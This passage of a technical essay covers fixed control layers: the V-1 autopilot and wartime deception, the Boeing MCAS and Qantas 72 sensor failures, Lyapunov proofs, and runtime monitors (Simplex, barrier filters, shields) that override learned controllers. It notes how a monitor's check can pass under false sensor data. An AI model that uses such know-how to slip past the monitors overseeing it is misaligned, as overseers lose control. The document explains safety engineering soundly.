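The autopilot could not learn from a miss, but if several missiles fell short, the crews could increase the starting count for the next ones. This was a second feedback loop, with people as the controller and reported impacts as the measurement, so in principle an adaptive layer sat above the fixed one. That layer could correct an average error, but not the effect of a wind that changed from one flight to the next.

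The loop depended on knowing where the missiles fell. German aircraft could not fly reconnaissance over London, so the Germans relied heavily on agents in Britain. The British had captured these agents and controlled their reports through the Double Cross System. The agents reported that the missiles were falling beyond the target, to encourage the Germans to shorten the range.

According to Brader's online summary of the memoir of the British intelligence scientist R. V. Jones, one method was for the agents to report the place where one missile had landed with the time at which another had. The launch crews knew when they had fired each missile, so they could match the reported time to a launch. If an agent reported a distant impact point with the time at which a missile had fallen short, the Germans would conclude that this missile had flown too far.

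German plots based on the agents' reports put the average impact on target, but according to Werrell it was about four miles to the south-south-east. Obituary notices in London newspapers gave an estimate only a mile and a half from the true average, until the British authorities stopped this source in July.

The Germans also tracked some V-1s directly, by taking bearings on radio transmitters the missiles carried. The bearings correctly showed that the missiles were falling short. The regiment's staff noticed that this conflicted with the agents' reports, but decided that the agents were reliable and that something must be wrong with the radio method.

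Sources disagree about whether the deception moved any impacts. Air & Space Forces Magazine states that the Germans changed their aim, so more bombs fell on less populated areas. Evans and Delaney doubt this, partly because German missile officers said they never changed their aiming points. The plots fit the officers' account better, since a staff that believed its missiles were on target had no reason to adjust them. The deception may have worked by preventing a correction, in which case the map of impacts would look the same as it would have without any deception.

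A correction would have moved the bombs towards more crowded districts, because the boroughs north of the Thames were about one and a half times as densely populated as those to the south. British statisticians calculated that shifting the average point of impact six miles to the south-east would reduce casualties by 12,000 a month. Herbert Morrison, the home security minister, argued against deliberately influencing where the bombs fell, and convinced the cabinet but not Churchill.

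Even with honest reports, the Germans could have improved the V-1's accuracy only a little. British analysts found that the impacts followed a normal distribution around their average point, with half of them inside a radius of roughly 12 km. In such a distribution, the density of impacts at a distance *b* from the centre is

e^(−*b*²/2σ²)

times the density at the centre. Here σ, the spread in any one direction, is about 10 km, and Evans and Delaney put the average impact 5.6 km south of Tower Bridge. Moving the average to the bridge would have increased the density of impacts there by about 16 per cent. The scatter would have remained.

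Premise 1 therefore describes the missile in flight better than it describes the whole weapon. The autopilot did not need to learn, but aiming the missile well required people who could learn. When false reports misled them, the autopilot still carried out the settings they chose.

### Steering the American copies by radio

The closest wartime example of an active controller above this kind of autopilot came from the United States. In 1944, the US Army Air Forces built a copy of the V-1, the JB-2, from salvaged parts. With preset controls like the German ones, it missed by an average of more than 8 miles at a range of 127 miles.

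Engineers then added a radar beacon and radio control. A ground radar could track the missile for about 100 miles, which gave its operators the position measurement that the autopilot lacked. One observer predicted errors of only 1,000 yards at 100 miles. But the average error was about 6 miles in 14 tests at 80 miles, and almost twice that in 20 tests at 127 miles.

The longer flights went beyond the radar's range, which may explain part of their error. Range cannot explain the miss at 80 miles, which was about 7.5 per cent of the distance, compared with a little over 6 per cent for preset controls at 127 miles. Measuring what the autopilot could not sense evidently helped only if the measurement was accurate and the operators turned it into good commands.

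### Guns, fighters and a toppled gyroscope

The V-1 could not detect an attack either. It held its course under fire, so gunners could predict its position accurately, as Collier points out. It was otherwise a difficult target because it was small and fast and had no crew to kill. By one British estimate, it was eight times as hard to attack as a piloted aircraft.

In mid-July 1944 the defenders moved their guns to the coast, where the radar had a clearer view and the guns no longer got in the way of the fighters. They also brought in better American radar, improved aiming equipment and shells that burst automatically near the target. In the first week after the move, the guns shot down 17 per cent of their targets. By the end of August they were shooting down 74 per cent. The V-1 had to survive the flight to reach its target, but survival was not among the quantities its autopilot controlled.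 Its rules stayed the same as the defences improved, because the missile could not detect the losses and had no way to evade.

Some pilots brought V-1s down without firing. On 23 June, Flying Officer K. Collis flew his Spitfire beside one and flipped it over with his wing. Four days later, the pilot of a Tempest fighter flipped another with his aircraft's slipstream. Air & Space Forces Magazine counts three V-1s destroyed by wing-tipping, while other counts reach at least sixteen.

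The method worked because it upset the gyroscope as well as the aircraft. A gyro of this type keeps its direction only while its gimbals can turn freely. If the airframe rolls too far, a gimbal reaches the end of its travel and the airframe drags the gyro round with it. The angle between the two then no longer shows which way is level or on course, but the rudder and elevators still respond to it.

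The V-1 had no quick way to recover from this. Its compass and brass strips could correct the gyro, but they were meant to remove slow drift. In the opening turn, its electromagnets moved the gyro by at most one degree per second. Even at that rate, they could have moved it only 12 degrees in 12 seconds, about the length of the missile's normal final dive.

Sperry's stabiliser coped with a man on the wing in 1914 because his weight tilted the aircraft by an amount the gyroscopes could still measure. Premise 1 depends on the same condition. A fixed mechanism can correct an unforeseen disturbance as long as its measurements remain meaningful and its controls are still strong enough to respond.

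## What can be proved about a fixed control layer, and how such layers have failed

Fixed, simple and verified are different properties of a control layer. The V-1's autopilot was fixed, and simple enough for one person to follow all its rules. Its designers tested it by firing missiles and recording where they landed. Verifying it would have required a proof, and the histories of the weapon don't mention one.

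The mathematics for such a proof had existed since 1892, when the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published a general method for showing that a moving system settles down. Applying it to an idealised version of the V-1's heading loop takes only a few lines.

### A proof that the heading loop settles

We can tell that a marble in a bowl will end up at the bottom without calculating its path, because friction keeps draining its energy. Lyapunov's method extends this idea to systems that have no literal energy. The engineer looks for a quantity that is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else, and that never rises as the system moves.

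Let ψ be the heading error, as before, and let *r* be the rate at which the nose is turning. The heading loop then consists of two equations:

dψ/d*t* = *r*

d*r*/d*t* = −*g*·*a*·ψ − *g*·*b*·*r*

The first only defines *r*. The second is the earlier equation of the loop, with *g*·*a* and *g*·*b* both positive. A suitable energy-like quantity is

*V* = ½·*r*² + ½·*g*·*a*·ψ².

The first term resembles the energy of a moving weight and the second the energy of a stretched spring. Squares cannot be negative, so *V* is zero only when the nose is on course and not turning.

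The next step is to find how *V* changes with time. Differentiating the two squares gives

d*V*/d*t* = *r*·(d*r*/d*t*) + *g*·*a*·ψ·(dψ/d*t*).

Substituting the two equations of the loop gives

d*V*/d*t* = *r*·(−*g*·*a*·ψ − *g*·*b*·*r*) + *g*·*a*·ψ·*r* = −*g*·*b*·*r*².

The two terms containing ψ cancel, leaving a square with a minus sign in front. *V* can therefore never rise.

This leaves a gap, because *V* stops falling at the end of a swing, when the nose is off course but momentarily still and *r* is zero. The nose could stay still only if d*r*/d*t* were also zero, and the second equation allows that only if ψ is zero. Otherwise, the rudder starts the nose moving again and *V* resumes its fall. A theorem called LaSalle's invariance principle then implies that both the error and the rate of turn shrink to zero.

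In the earlier numerical example, *g*·*a* was 1, *g*·*b* was 1.4 and the nose started 10 degrees off course. *V* falls from 50 to about 18 after 1.6 seconds, 0.75 after 3.1 seconds and 0.1 after 4.7 seconds. At 3.1 seconds the nose is only 0.2 degrees off course, but it is still turning at 1.2 degrees per second, so it overshoots.

The same function also gives a limit on the error. With *g*·*a* equal to 1, the sum ψ² + *r*² never exceeds its starting value. If the nose is 6 degrees off course and swinging outwards at 8 degrees per second, the sum starts at 36 + 64 = 100, so the error will never exceed 10 degrees. An engineer who must keep the error within 15 degrees can accept any starting state in which the sum is at most 225, and the proof covers all of these infinitely many states.

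### What the proof assumes

The proof is correct, but it applies to a real missile only under four assumptions.

1. **The model of the aircraft is correct.** The second equation has the rudder responding instantly. If the rudder instead responds to readings that are 0.74 seconds old, the loop in the numerical example swings from side to side for ever, and with any longer delay the swings grow.
2. **The sensor readings are true.** Suppose the gyro's reading is 20 degrees too high. The rudder then acts on ψ + 20 instead of ψ, and the proof works just as well with that substitution. The nose provably settles 20 degrees to the left of its course.
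3. **The controls are strong enough.** Suppose a damaged wing accelerates the nose to the right at 6 degrees per second squared, and the rudder can supply only 5 in the other direction. The rudder moves the right way and stays there, but after 10 seconds the nose has swung 50 degrees.
4. **The written requirement is the right one.** The proof shows that the heading error shrinks to zero. It does not concern the wind, the missile's track over the ground or the choice of target.

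Engineers can often replace an assumption with a weaker one. For example, the argument above holds for every positive value of *g*, so the designer of an idealised loop without delay does not need to know how powerful the rudder is. A more elaborate proof can allow for delay or sensor error up to set limits, but it then depends on those limits being right.

### Why a neural network is harder to prove safe

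The cancellation in the proof worked because the rudder's rule was a short formula. If a neural network moves the rudder, the formula may contain thousands or millions of terms. Many networks consist of units that pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. Such a network follows one linear rule for each combination of active units. Fifty units allow up to about a million billion combinations, and a proof may have to cover each one that can occur.

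Researchers also train networks to find the energy-like function. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes the usual procedure. A learner program trains a controller together with a certificate, a function that proves the controller safe if it meets certain conditions. A verifier program then searches for a state in which the conditions fail. Any such state goes into the training data, and the cycle repeats until the certificate passes or time runs out.

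One kind of certificate is a barrier function. It must be zero or positive at every permitted starting state and negative at every unsafe state, and it must not drop below zero as the system moves. For the heading example, 225 − ψ² − *r*² is a barrier function that shows the error stays within 15 degrees, and a person can check it by hand. When the barrier function is a network, a computer has to check it across all possible states.

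The computation needed to do so grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the system. The heading loop has two, ψ and *r*. A grid with 100 steps in each direction has 10,000 points, which a computer can check almost at once. A rigid aircraft has twelve, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation, so the equivalent grid has 10²⁴ points. A computer checking a billion points per second would take about 32 million years. Better methods than a uniform grid exist, but Henzinger and colleagues describe exponential growth as a general obstacle to finding and checking certificates.

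Their solution is to check only the states the system could reach soon. While the machine operates, a monitor calculates a region certain to contain its path over the next few seconds, and a verifier checks the certificate in that region. The monitor does not need access to the steering network. If it takes a reading every 0.1 seconds and the machine needs 3 seconds to stop, each check has to cover the next 3.2 seconds and finish within 0.1 seconds. If these conditions hold, the warning provably comes in time. In a case study of a satellite approaching another spacecraft, the monitor detected faulty certificates with little extra computation.

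This makes networks usable where an exhaustive check would take too much computation, but the guarantee is weaker than the one for the heading loop. The Lyapunov proof is completed before launch and covers the whole flight, while the monitor covers only a few seconds at a time and needs a safe action to fall back on when a check fails. Both depend on the same four assumptions. A false sensor reading would put the monitor's region in the wrong place, and the check could then pass for states the machine was not in.

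### MCAS and the false angle

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in redesigned housings that tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing stalls if this angle becomes too large. Boeing countered the tendency with changes to the airframe and a hand-written software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), one purpose was to make the aircraft handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no new simulator training.

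The rules of MCAS were short:

- It could act only when a pilot was flying manually with the wing flaps retracted.
- If the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold, it tilted the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down. It moved the stabiliser by about 0.27 degrees per second, up to 2.5 degrees at low speed.
- When the measured angle fell below the threshold, it moved the stabiliser back.
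- If a pilot used the electric trim switches, which also move the stabiliser, MCAS stopped. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, it began again.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on only one.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left sensor that a repair firm had most likely miscalibrated. It read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. Once the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) counts more than 20 nose-down inputs in the last six minutes.

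The captain kept control by trimming the nose back up after each MCAS input, but did not explain this when he handed over to the first officer. In the next eight seconds, MCAS lowered the trim setting from 5.4 to 3.4, and the first officer raised it by only 0.2. As MCAS made further inputs, the pull needed on the control column rose to 103 pounds. Certification rules allow at most 75 pounds, applied briefly and with both hands. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

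MCAS followed its rules throughout, but those rules assumed that the sensor reading was accurate, and it wasn't. The same assumption fails in the heading loop when the gyro reads 20 degrees too high. A correct proof that MCAS pushed the nose down whenever the measured angle was excessive would not have prevented the crash.

In its safety assessment, Boeing also treated the pilots as the backup if MCAS activated wrongly. It expected them to notice the movement, pull back on the column, trim away the force and, if necessary, turn off the electric trim with the cutout switches. Following official guidance, it assumed a crew would respond within 3 seconds, by which time MCAS would have moved the stabiliser by 0.81 degrees. KNKT found that the captain pulled on the column in under 2 seconds but began to trim only after 10, when MCAS had completed its first input.

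The same sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and gave the crew conflicting speed and height readings. Their manuals did not mention MCAS. The day before, a different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft. They took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem, used the cutout switches and landed safely.

Boeing had simulated unwanted stabiliser movement, but without the false sensor reading that might cause it, so its test pilots did not face the other alarms such a reading would trigger. Its engineers discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected pilots to trim out each one. Investigators disagree about how large a movement the simulations covered. KNKT found they reached only 0.6 degrees, MCAS's limit at high speed. The NTSB reports that Boeing repeated the assessment in a simulator after extending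 MCAS to low speeds in 2016.

Based on the tests, Boeing rated an unwanted activation as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", so the rules did not require a systematic search for single faults that could cause one. KNKT concluded that such a search could have exposed the dependence on one sensor. It also argued that Boeing should have foreseen sensor failures, citing 25 earlier cases over 17 years in which a 737's stall warning had gone off during or shortly after take-off.

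The second crash came less than five months later, on 10 March 2019. Shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa, its left sensor reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down twice. This crew did use the cutout switches, but the aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder logged two brief electric trim inputs, so the switches were probably no longer in the cutout position. Five seconds later MCAS activated again. All 157 people on board died, bringing the total for the two crashes to 346.

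Official bodies describe the causes of this crash differently. The Ethiopian report, quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, gives the most probable cause as repeated MCAS inputs from a false angle reading. BEA's *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, the French investigators' summary, lists sensor damage and inappropriate crew actions alongside MCAS. The NTSB later objected that the Ethiopian report left out evidence that the sensor's vane had broken off in an impact, most likely with a bird. All three accounts include a false reading and a fixed rule that acted on it.

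### Qantas flight 72 and the 1.2-second gap

The Airbus A330 compared several sensors to protect against false readings. It carried three units that supplied air data and orientation, each with its own value for the angle of attack. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), a report by Australia's transport safety investigators, the ATSB, the flight control computers used the average of the first two values when all three agreed. If either of those two differed significantly from the others, the computers ignored the new data and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds.

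This worked well against a single false spike. But a second spike could get through if it arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the remembered value expired. For example, if the true angle was 2 degrees and the spike was 50, the average of the two would be 26 degrees, which would look like a deep stall.

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of the three units began sending intermittent false values. Its processor was probably mislabelling data, so that values of other quantities arrived as angles of attack. The unit marked the false air data as valid. Two minutes later, the computers commanded a dive. The command lasted less than two seconds, but the dive threw almost everyone without a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, weaker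 dive followed less than three minutes after the first.

As with MCAS, the broken assumption concerned sensor readings, but it was narrower. Airbus's design could tolerate one faulty unit unless the unit's errors recurred at a particular interval. Peer reviews, a safety assessment, simulations and tests in 1991 and 1992 all failed to reveal this weakness, and the ATSB found that none of them fully covered frequent spikes from one unit.

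Testing was unlikely to find the fault by chance. A330s and similar A340s had flown more than 28 million hours, and this was the only flight on which the fault was known to have caused a dive. The ATSB classed the fault as "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic" because it was unlikely to cause anything worse than injuries, and it was rare enough to meet the certification standard for that class.

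A proof might have done better, because the rule involved only three inputs and a timer. If the requirement had been that false data from one unit must never trigger a dive, whatever its timing, a program that searched every sequence of spikes would have found the 1.2-second case. But someone would first have had to include repeated spikes in the model, and the designers had not considered them carefully enough.

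### The YFQ-42A and the wrong weight

The YFQ-42A is a prototype uncrewed fighter that General Atomics is building for the US Air Force. On 6 April 2026, one crashed shortly after take-off from a company-owned airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft".

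The fault was in the YFQ-42A's autopilot, not in the "AI pilot" that the aircraft's design also includes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) explains that the autopilot belongs to separate software that handles the basics of flying. In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026), General Atomics president David Alexander traced the fault to a newly designed, high-performance autopilot. It had made about 43 flights, compared with 9.3 million flight hours for the company's standard autopilot.

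The new autopilot used non-linear inversion, which starts from the desired motion and works backwards through a model of the aircraft to find the control movements that should produce it. Engineers write the model and the calculation, so this appears to have been a fixed-logic layer, although the company has not said explicitly that it had no learned components.

Such a calculation depends heavily on weight and balance. In the heading loop, inversion would mean dividing the desired turning acceleration by *g*, the power of the rudder. If the true *g* is twice the value in the model, every correction is twice as strong as intended. With the numbers used earlier, this reduces the longest delay the loop can tolerate from 0.74 seconds to 0.46. If the aircraft's weight is greater than its value in the model, the aircraft responds too weakly. A misplaced centre of gravity changes both the leverage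 of the controls and the aircraft's natural stability in pitch.

General Atomics gives no figures for the error and does not explain how it brought the aircraft down. Its short account is enough to identify the assumption that failed, which was that the model was correct. Nothing in it suggests a false sensor reading or a controller too complicated for people to understand.

The flight record could not have ruled out such a fault. Even 43 flights without a crash would be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a crash rate of up to about 7 per cent per flight. The standard autopilot's 9.3 million hours were strong evidence about that autopilot but very little evidence about its replacement. The Air Force defended the programme by saying that it accepts risk in testing to avoid it in operations, and the flaw did appear in a test with nobody on board.

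### Faults that people could find and correct

A defender of fixed layers can reply that engineers found each of these faults, described it in a sentence or two and corrected it. The revised 737 MAX software compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and keeps MCAS off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. The differences on the two fatal flights were about 20 and 59 degrees, so it is easy to check that this rule would have stopped MCAS both times. MCAS now also acts only once each time the angle rises too high. Airbus redesigned the way its flight computers handle angle-of-attack data. General Atomics flew a corrected YFQ-42A within about six weeks, after a joint review with the Air Force.

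Correcting a learned controller is harder. Its response to a false reading may depend on thousands of numbers, and an engineer can't identify any one of them as the mistake. The usual remedy is to add the failed case to the training data and retrain, as in the cycle of learner and verifier. But retraining can change how the controller behaves in situations it used to handle well, so engineers have to recheck those too. When they change a short fixed rule, they can often see which cases the change affects.

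The reply is good on correcting faults but weaker on discovering them, because people found all three faults only after an aircraft had crashed or injured its passengers. Engineers could have read the 1.2-second rule at any time in the sixteen years before it injured anyone. Premise 3, that the behaviour of a fixed mechanism can be checked in advance, therefore holds only for the conditions that somebody thought to check.

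A clear description of a fault also doesn't protect anyone until the aircraft is corrected. Eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent operators a bulletin about unwanted nose-down trim caused by a false angle-ofattack reading, and soon afterwards it told them about MCAS itself. The Ethiopian Airlines aircraft that crashed four months later still had the original MCAS logic.

On the other hand, engineers can sometimes correct a fixed rule without fully understanding what set it off. Investigators never established why the Qantas unit began producing spikes. They judged software bugs, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference each unlikely. A high-energy particle striking a chip remained possible but unconfirmed. Airbus could still fix the flight computers, because its engineers could work out from the rule how the computers would respond to a spike, whatever its cause.

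## How a fixed layer overrides a learned controller

The V-1's autopilot never rejected a setting. Its closest equivalent to a check was the end of the barometer's dial, which on one version stopped at 1,000 millibars. In a standard atmosphere, that pressure corresponds to about 110 metres above sea level, so a crew could still have sent the missile into the hills south of London. An overriding layer would have to reject such a setting, which requires a test that detects the danger early enough and a safe action to replace the command.

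Engineers use three main methods to override a learned controller. Simplex switches to a backup controller, a barrier-function filter changes the command as little as possible, and a shield permits only actions from a list worked out in advance. A jet that must stay above a minimum height, or floor, can illustrate all three.

### The safe set of a diving jet

Suppose the jet is sinking at 60 m/s and can pull up hard enough to reduce its sink rate by 20 m/s every second. It needs 3 seconds to level off. With sink rate *v* and pull-up *a*, the height it loses on the way is

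*v*²/(2*a*) = 60²/(2 × 20) = 90 m.

If half a second passes between the monitor's decision and the start of the pull-up, the jet sinks another 30 metres. The monitor must therefore act by the time the jet is 120 metres above the floor.

At 80 metres the jet has not yet broken the limit, but it can no longer avoid doing so. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that is within the limits now, from the safe set, which contains the states from which a controller can keep the system within them. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set but not in the safe set. For the jet, with height *z* above the floor and delay *d*, the safe set is

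*z* ≥ *v*²/(2*a*) + *v*·*d*.

Because the sink rate is squared, the height a jet needs to stop its descent rises faster than the sink rate itself. A jet sinking at 30 m/s needs 37.5 metres, while one sinking at 120 m/s needs 420.

The formula also assumes a constant sink rate during the delay. If a learned controller pushes the nose down during that half second, so that the sink rate grows by 10 m/s every second, the jet needs about 137 metres instead of 120. A careful designer therefore assumes the worst command the learned controller could give.

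Few machines have such a simple formula. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative, which is to repeatedly simulate the backup controller from the current state while the machine is running, and check that it brings the machine to a condition already known to be safe. This could be a standstill for a car or a circling pattern for an aeroplane. The simulation saves work beforehand but takes more computing during operation, and longer predictions are more sensitive to noise and model errors.

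### Simplex: switching to a backup controller

Simplex began as a way to update software in factories and defence systems without stopping them. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose researchers had demonstrated a better process. The line manager refused to install it because the last change to the control code had halted production. Running copies of the software on several computers and taking a majority vote would not have helped. A new version installed on a minority of the computers would be outvoted, while one installed on a majority would win the vote even when a bug made its output wrong.

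Simplex instead runs the new controller alongside a trusted one and evaluates the new one by its effect on the system being controlled. In a demonstration, audience members inserted bugs of their choice into software that was balancing a pendulum upright. According to Sha and colleagues, the changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program that they have proved correct and a fast one that they have not. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add or delete items, and a small checker confirms that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list. The answer is always correct, however bad the fast program is. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha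 supervised, describes Simplex more generally as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

A flight command is harder to check than a sorted list, because no quick test shows whether a turn is the right one. Simplex tests only whether the backup controller could still recover the aircraft afterwards. It rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the others, giving them what Sha calls "the benefit of doubt". A learned controller could therefore fly the jet to the wrong airport without having any of its commands rejected.

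For the jet, each cycle has four steps:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the jet's height and sink rate at the next check if the jet carries out the command.
3. If the predicted state is in the safe set, the command passes.
4. If it is not, the backup controller levels the wings and pulls up.

The interval between checks adds to the margin. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the jet, sinking at 60 m/s, drops 6 metres between checks, so the monitor may have to act as high as 126 metres.

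The better the backup controller, the more freedom the learned one has. If the backup could reduce the sink rate by only 10 m/s each second, the jet would need 210 metres instead of 120, and the monitor would interrupt many harmless descents. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller was new and complex. Its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747, which were trusted largely because the 747 had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller was supposed to keep the aircraft in conditions that the secondary one could handle.

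A fixed layer also needs a rule for returning control to the learned controller. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) notes that in the traditional design the backup controller keeps control permanently. If the monitor instead returns control as soon as the jet re-enters the safe set, a learned controller that still commands a dive will be overruled again moments later. The jet then alternates between diving and pulling up, an effect called chatter, which wears out the controls and alarms the passengers. A common remedy is to set two thresholds. For example, the backup might take over at 120 metres but return control only when the jet is level and 200 metres up. Phan and colleagues' version returns control and also retrains the network after an unsafe command.

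The distance counter that started the V-1's final dive was its one switch that took control away permanently. In form, this resembles a Simplex takeover in which control is never handed back, since a fixed mechanism acted when a measured quantity crossed a threshold. But the counter did not check any command, and it made the missile crash instead of returning it to safe flight.

### Barrier-function filters: changing the command as little as possible

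A switch replaces the whole command even if it was only slightly too steep, whereas a barrier-function filter adjusts it. The adjustment is easiest to calculate in a simpler model, in which the learned controller commands a vertical speed and the jet reaches it immediately.

Let the floor be 300 metres above sea level and the jet's height *h* be 340 metres. The barrier function is the height above the floor, *b* = *h* − 300, which is now 40. The filter allows *b* to shrink, but more slowly the smaller it gets:

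d*b*/d*t* ≥ −*k*·*b*.

With a rate constant *k* of 0.5 per second, the right-hand side is −20 m/s. In this model d*b*/d*t* is simply the vertical speed *u*, so the fastest permitted descent is 20 m/s. If the learned controller commands a descent of 35 m/s, the filter looks for the permitted value closest to it, which is 20. In general it solves

minimise (*u* − *u*des)² subject to *u* ≥ −*k*·*b*,

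where *u*des is the learned controller's command. A commanded descent of 10 m/s would pass unchanged.

If the learned controller keeps commanding a descent of 35 m/s, the fixed layer permits only a slower descent as the jet gets lower. After 2 seconds the jet is 14.7 metres above the floor and descending at 7.4 m/s. After 4 seconds it is 5.4 metres above the floor and descending at 2.7 m/s. In the model, it never reaches the floor.

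The V-1's barometer followed a similar rule, but it always steered the missile towards its set height. The filter uses the same kind of rule only as a limit, and above 370 metres it would not change even the 35 m/s command.

The filter begins to slow the jet at 370 metres, 70 metres above the floor, even though in a model where the jet can stop its descent at once, it could safely sink at 35 m/s almost to the floor. Doubling *k* would reduce that margin to 35 metres, but a real jet could not slow its descent that quickly. Its sink rate would at first have to fall by 35 m/s each second, and the pull-up can manage only 20. With *k* at 0.5, the sink rate has to fall by only 17.5 m/s each second at first, which is just within the jet's limit.

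For the faster descent at 60 m/s, even a *k* of 0.5 is too high, because it would require an upward acceleration of 30 m/s². The designer could lower *k* to one third, but the filter would then start to act 180 metres above the floor, twice the distance that the pull-up needs without a delay. It is better to include the stopping distance in the barrier function, with *b* = *z* − *v*²/(2*a*) while the jet is sinking. The filter and the Simplex monitor can then protect the same safe set and differ only in what they do near its edge.

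Finding such a function is often hard. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, call it an open problem for nonlinear systems with limited controls. They list further costs:

- For some systems the minimisation has no simple form, and engineers can't easily guarantee that the computer will finish it in time.
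- Limits can conflict. A floor and a nearby aircraft overhead might leave no permitted command at all, and the guarantee then fails.
- Small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can turn a limit on and off repeatedly, which causes chatter.

Hobbs and colleagues disagree about chatter, writing that filters eliminate it because their output changes smoothly. The jet example supports this view. If the height reading is wrong by a metre, the permitted descent changes by only 0.5 m/s, whereas the same error near a switching threshold could switch the jet between a dive and a full pull-up. But the smoothness depends on a suitable barrier function and frequent updates. If the filter recalculated only every 3 seconds, the jet could sink at 20 m/s for the whole interval and end 20 metres below the floor.

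### Shielding: a list of permitted actions

A shield suits systems whose states and actions can be listed. Hobbs and colleagues note that the term often refers to a layer that overrides a controller while it learns by trial and error, although the layer can stay in place afterwards.

We can build one for the jet by dividing time into one-second steps and height into 10-metre steps, and limiting the sink rate to 0, 20, 40 or 60 m/s. Each second, the jet can pull up to lower its sink rate by 20 m/s, hold its sink rate, or push down to raise it by 20 m/s. During that second, it loses height at the average of the old and new rates.

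A computer then works backwards from failure, first marking every state below the floor as lost. It then repeatedly marks any state in which every available action leads to a lost one. For example, a jet exactly at the floor and sinking at 20 m/s loses 10 metres even if it pulls up, so the first pass marks that state. The second pass marks the state 30 metres above the floor and sinking at 40 m/s, because pulling up there leads to the state just marked. The third marks 80 metres and 60 m/s for the same reason. When a pass marks nothing new, the unmarked states form the safe set, and an action is permitted if it leads to a state in that set.

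| Sink rate | Lowest height for pulling up | Lowest height for holding | Lowest height for pushing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | Already level | 0 m | 20 m |
| 20 m/s | 10 m | 30 m | 70 m |
| 40 m/s | 40 m | 80 m | 140 m |
| 60 m/s | 90 m | 150 m | Not available |

At 120 metres and 60 m/s, the only permitted action is to pull up. The 90 metres in the last row is the stopping distance from the formula. Holding needs 150 metres instead of 120 because each choice now lasts a full second, during which the jet sinks 60 metres. Longer time steps therefore make the shield intervene at a greater height.

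The shield can give the learned controller a list of permitted actions before the controller chooses, or it can replace a forbidden choice afterwards. Some rules also require the shield to remember what has happened. If the floor applies only until air traffic control clears the jet to land, for example, the shield needs one table for before the clearance, another for after it, and a rule for switching from the first to the second. A set of remembered conditions with rules for moving between them is called an automaton.

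Looking up an action in a table takes almost no time, but the table grows quickly as the system becomes more complicated. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, outputs either "clear of conflict", which allows any command, or a left or right turn that overrides the command. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) reports that its lookup table took up hundreds of gigabytes. To make it practical, engineers compressed the table into neural networks, which lost some detail. This replaced a fixed table with a learned controller, so a proof about the table would no longer have covered the system that flew.

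### Black-Box Simplex: checking the backup during operation

In Black-Box Simplex, a monitor checks each plan from the backup controller before relying on it, so nobody has to prove the backup controller safe beforehand. Mehmood and colleagues developed this method because there is no direct way to construct a trusted backup controller and monitor for nonlinear systems.

The monitor always keeps one complete plan that it has already found to be safe indefinitely. For the jet, the plan might be to pull up and then fly level. As an example, suppose the jet is 130 metres above the floor and sinking at 60 m/s, with a decision every half second and no other delay.

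1. The learned controller proposes to keep sinking at 60 m/s for the next half second.
2. The backup controller adds a recovery to this command, in this case a full pull-up.
3. The monitor simulates the combined plan. The jet sinks to 100 metres, pulls up and levels off at 10 metres.
4. Because the jet stays above the floor, the monitor stores the new plan in place of the old one, and the jet carries out its first command.

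Half a second later the jet is at 100 metres, and the learned controller proposes the same command again. The combined plan would now take the jet to 70 metres and then, during the pull-up, to 20 metres below the floor. The monitor rejects it and continues with the stored plan, whose next command is to pull up. The jet levels off 10 metres above the floor.

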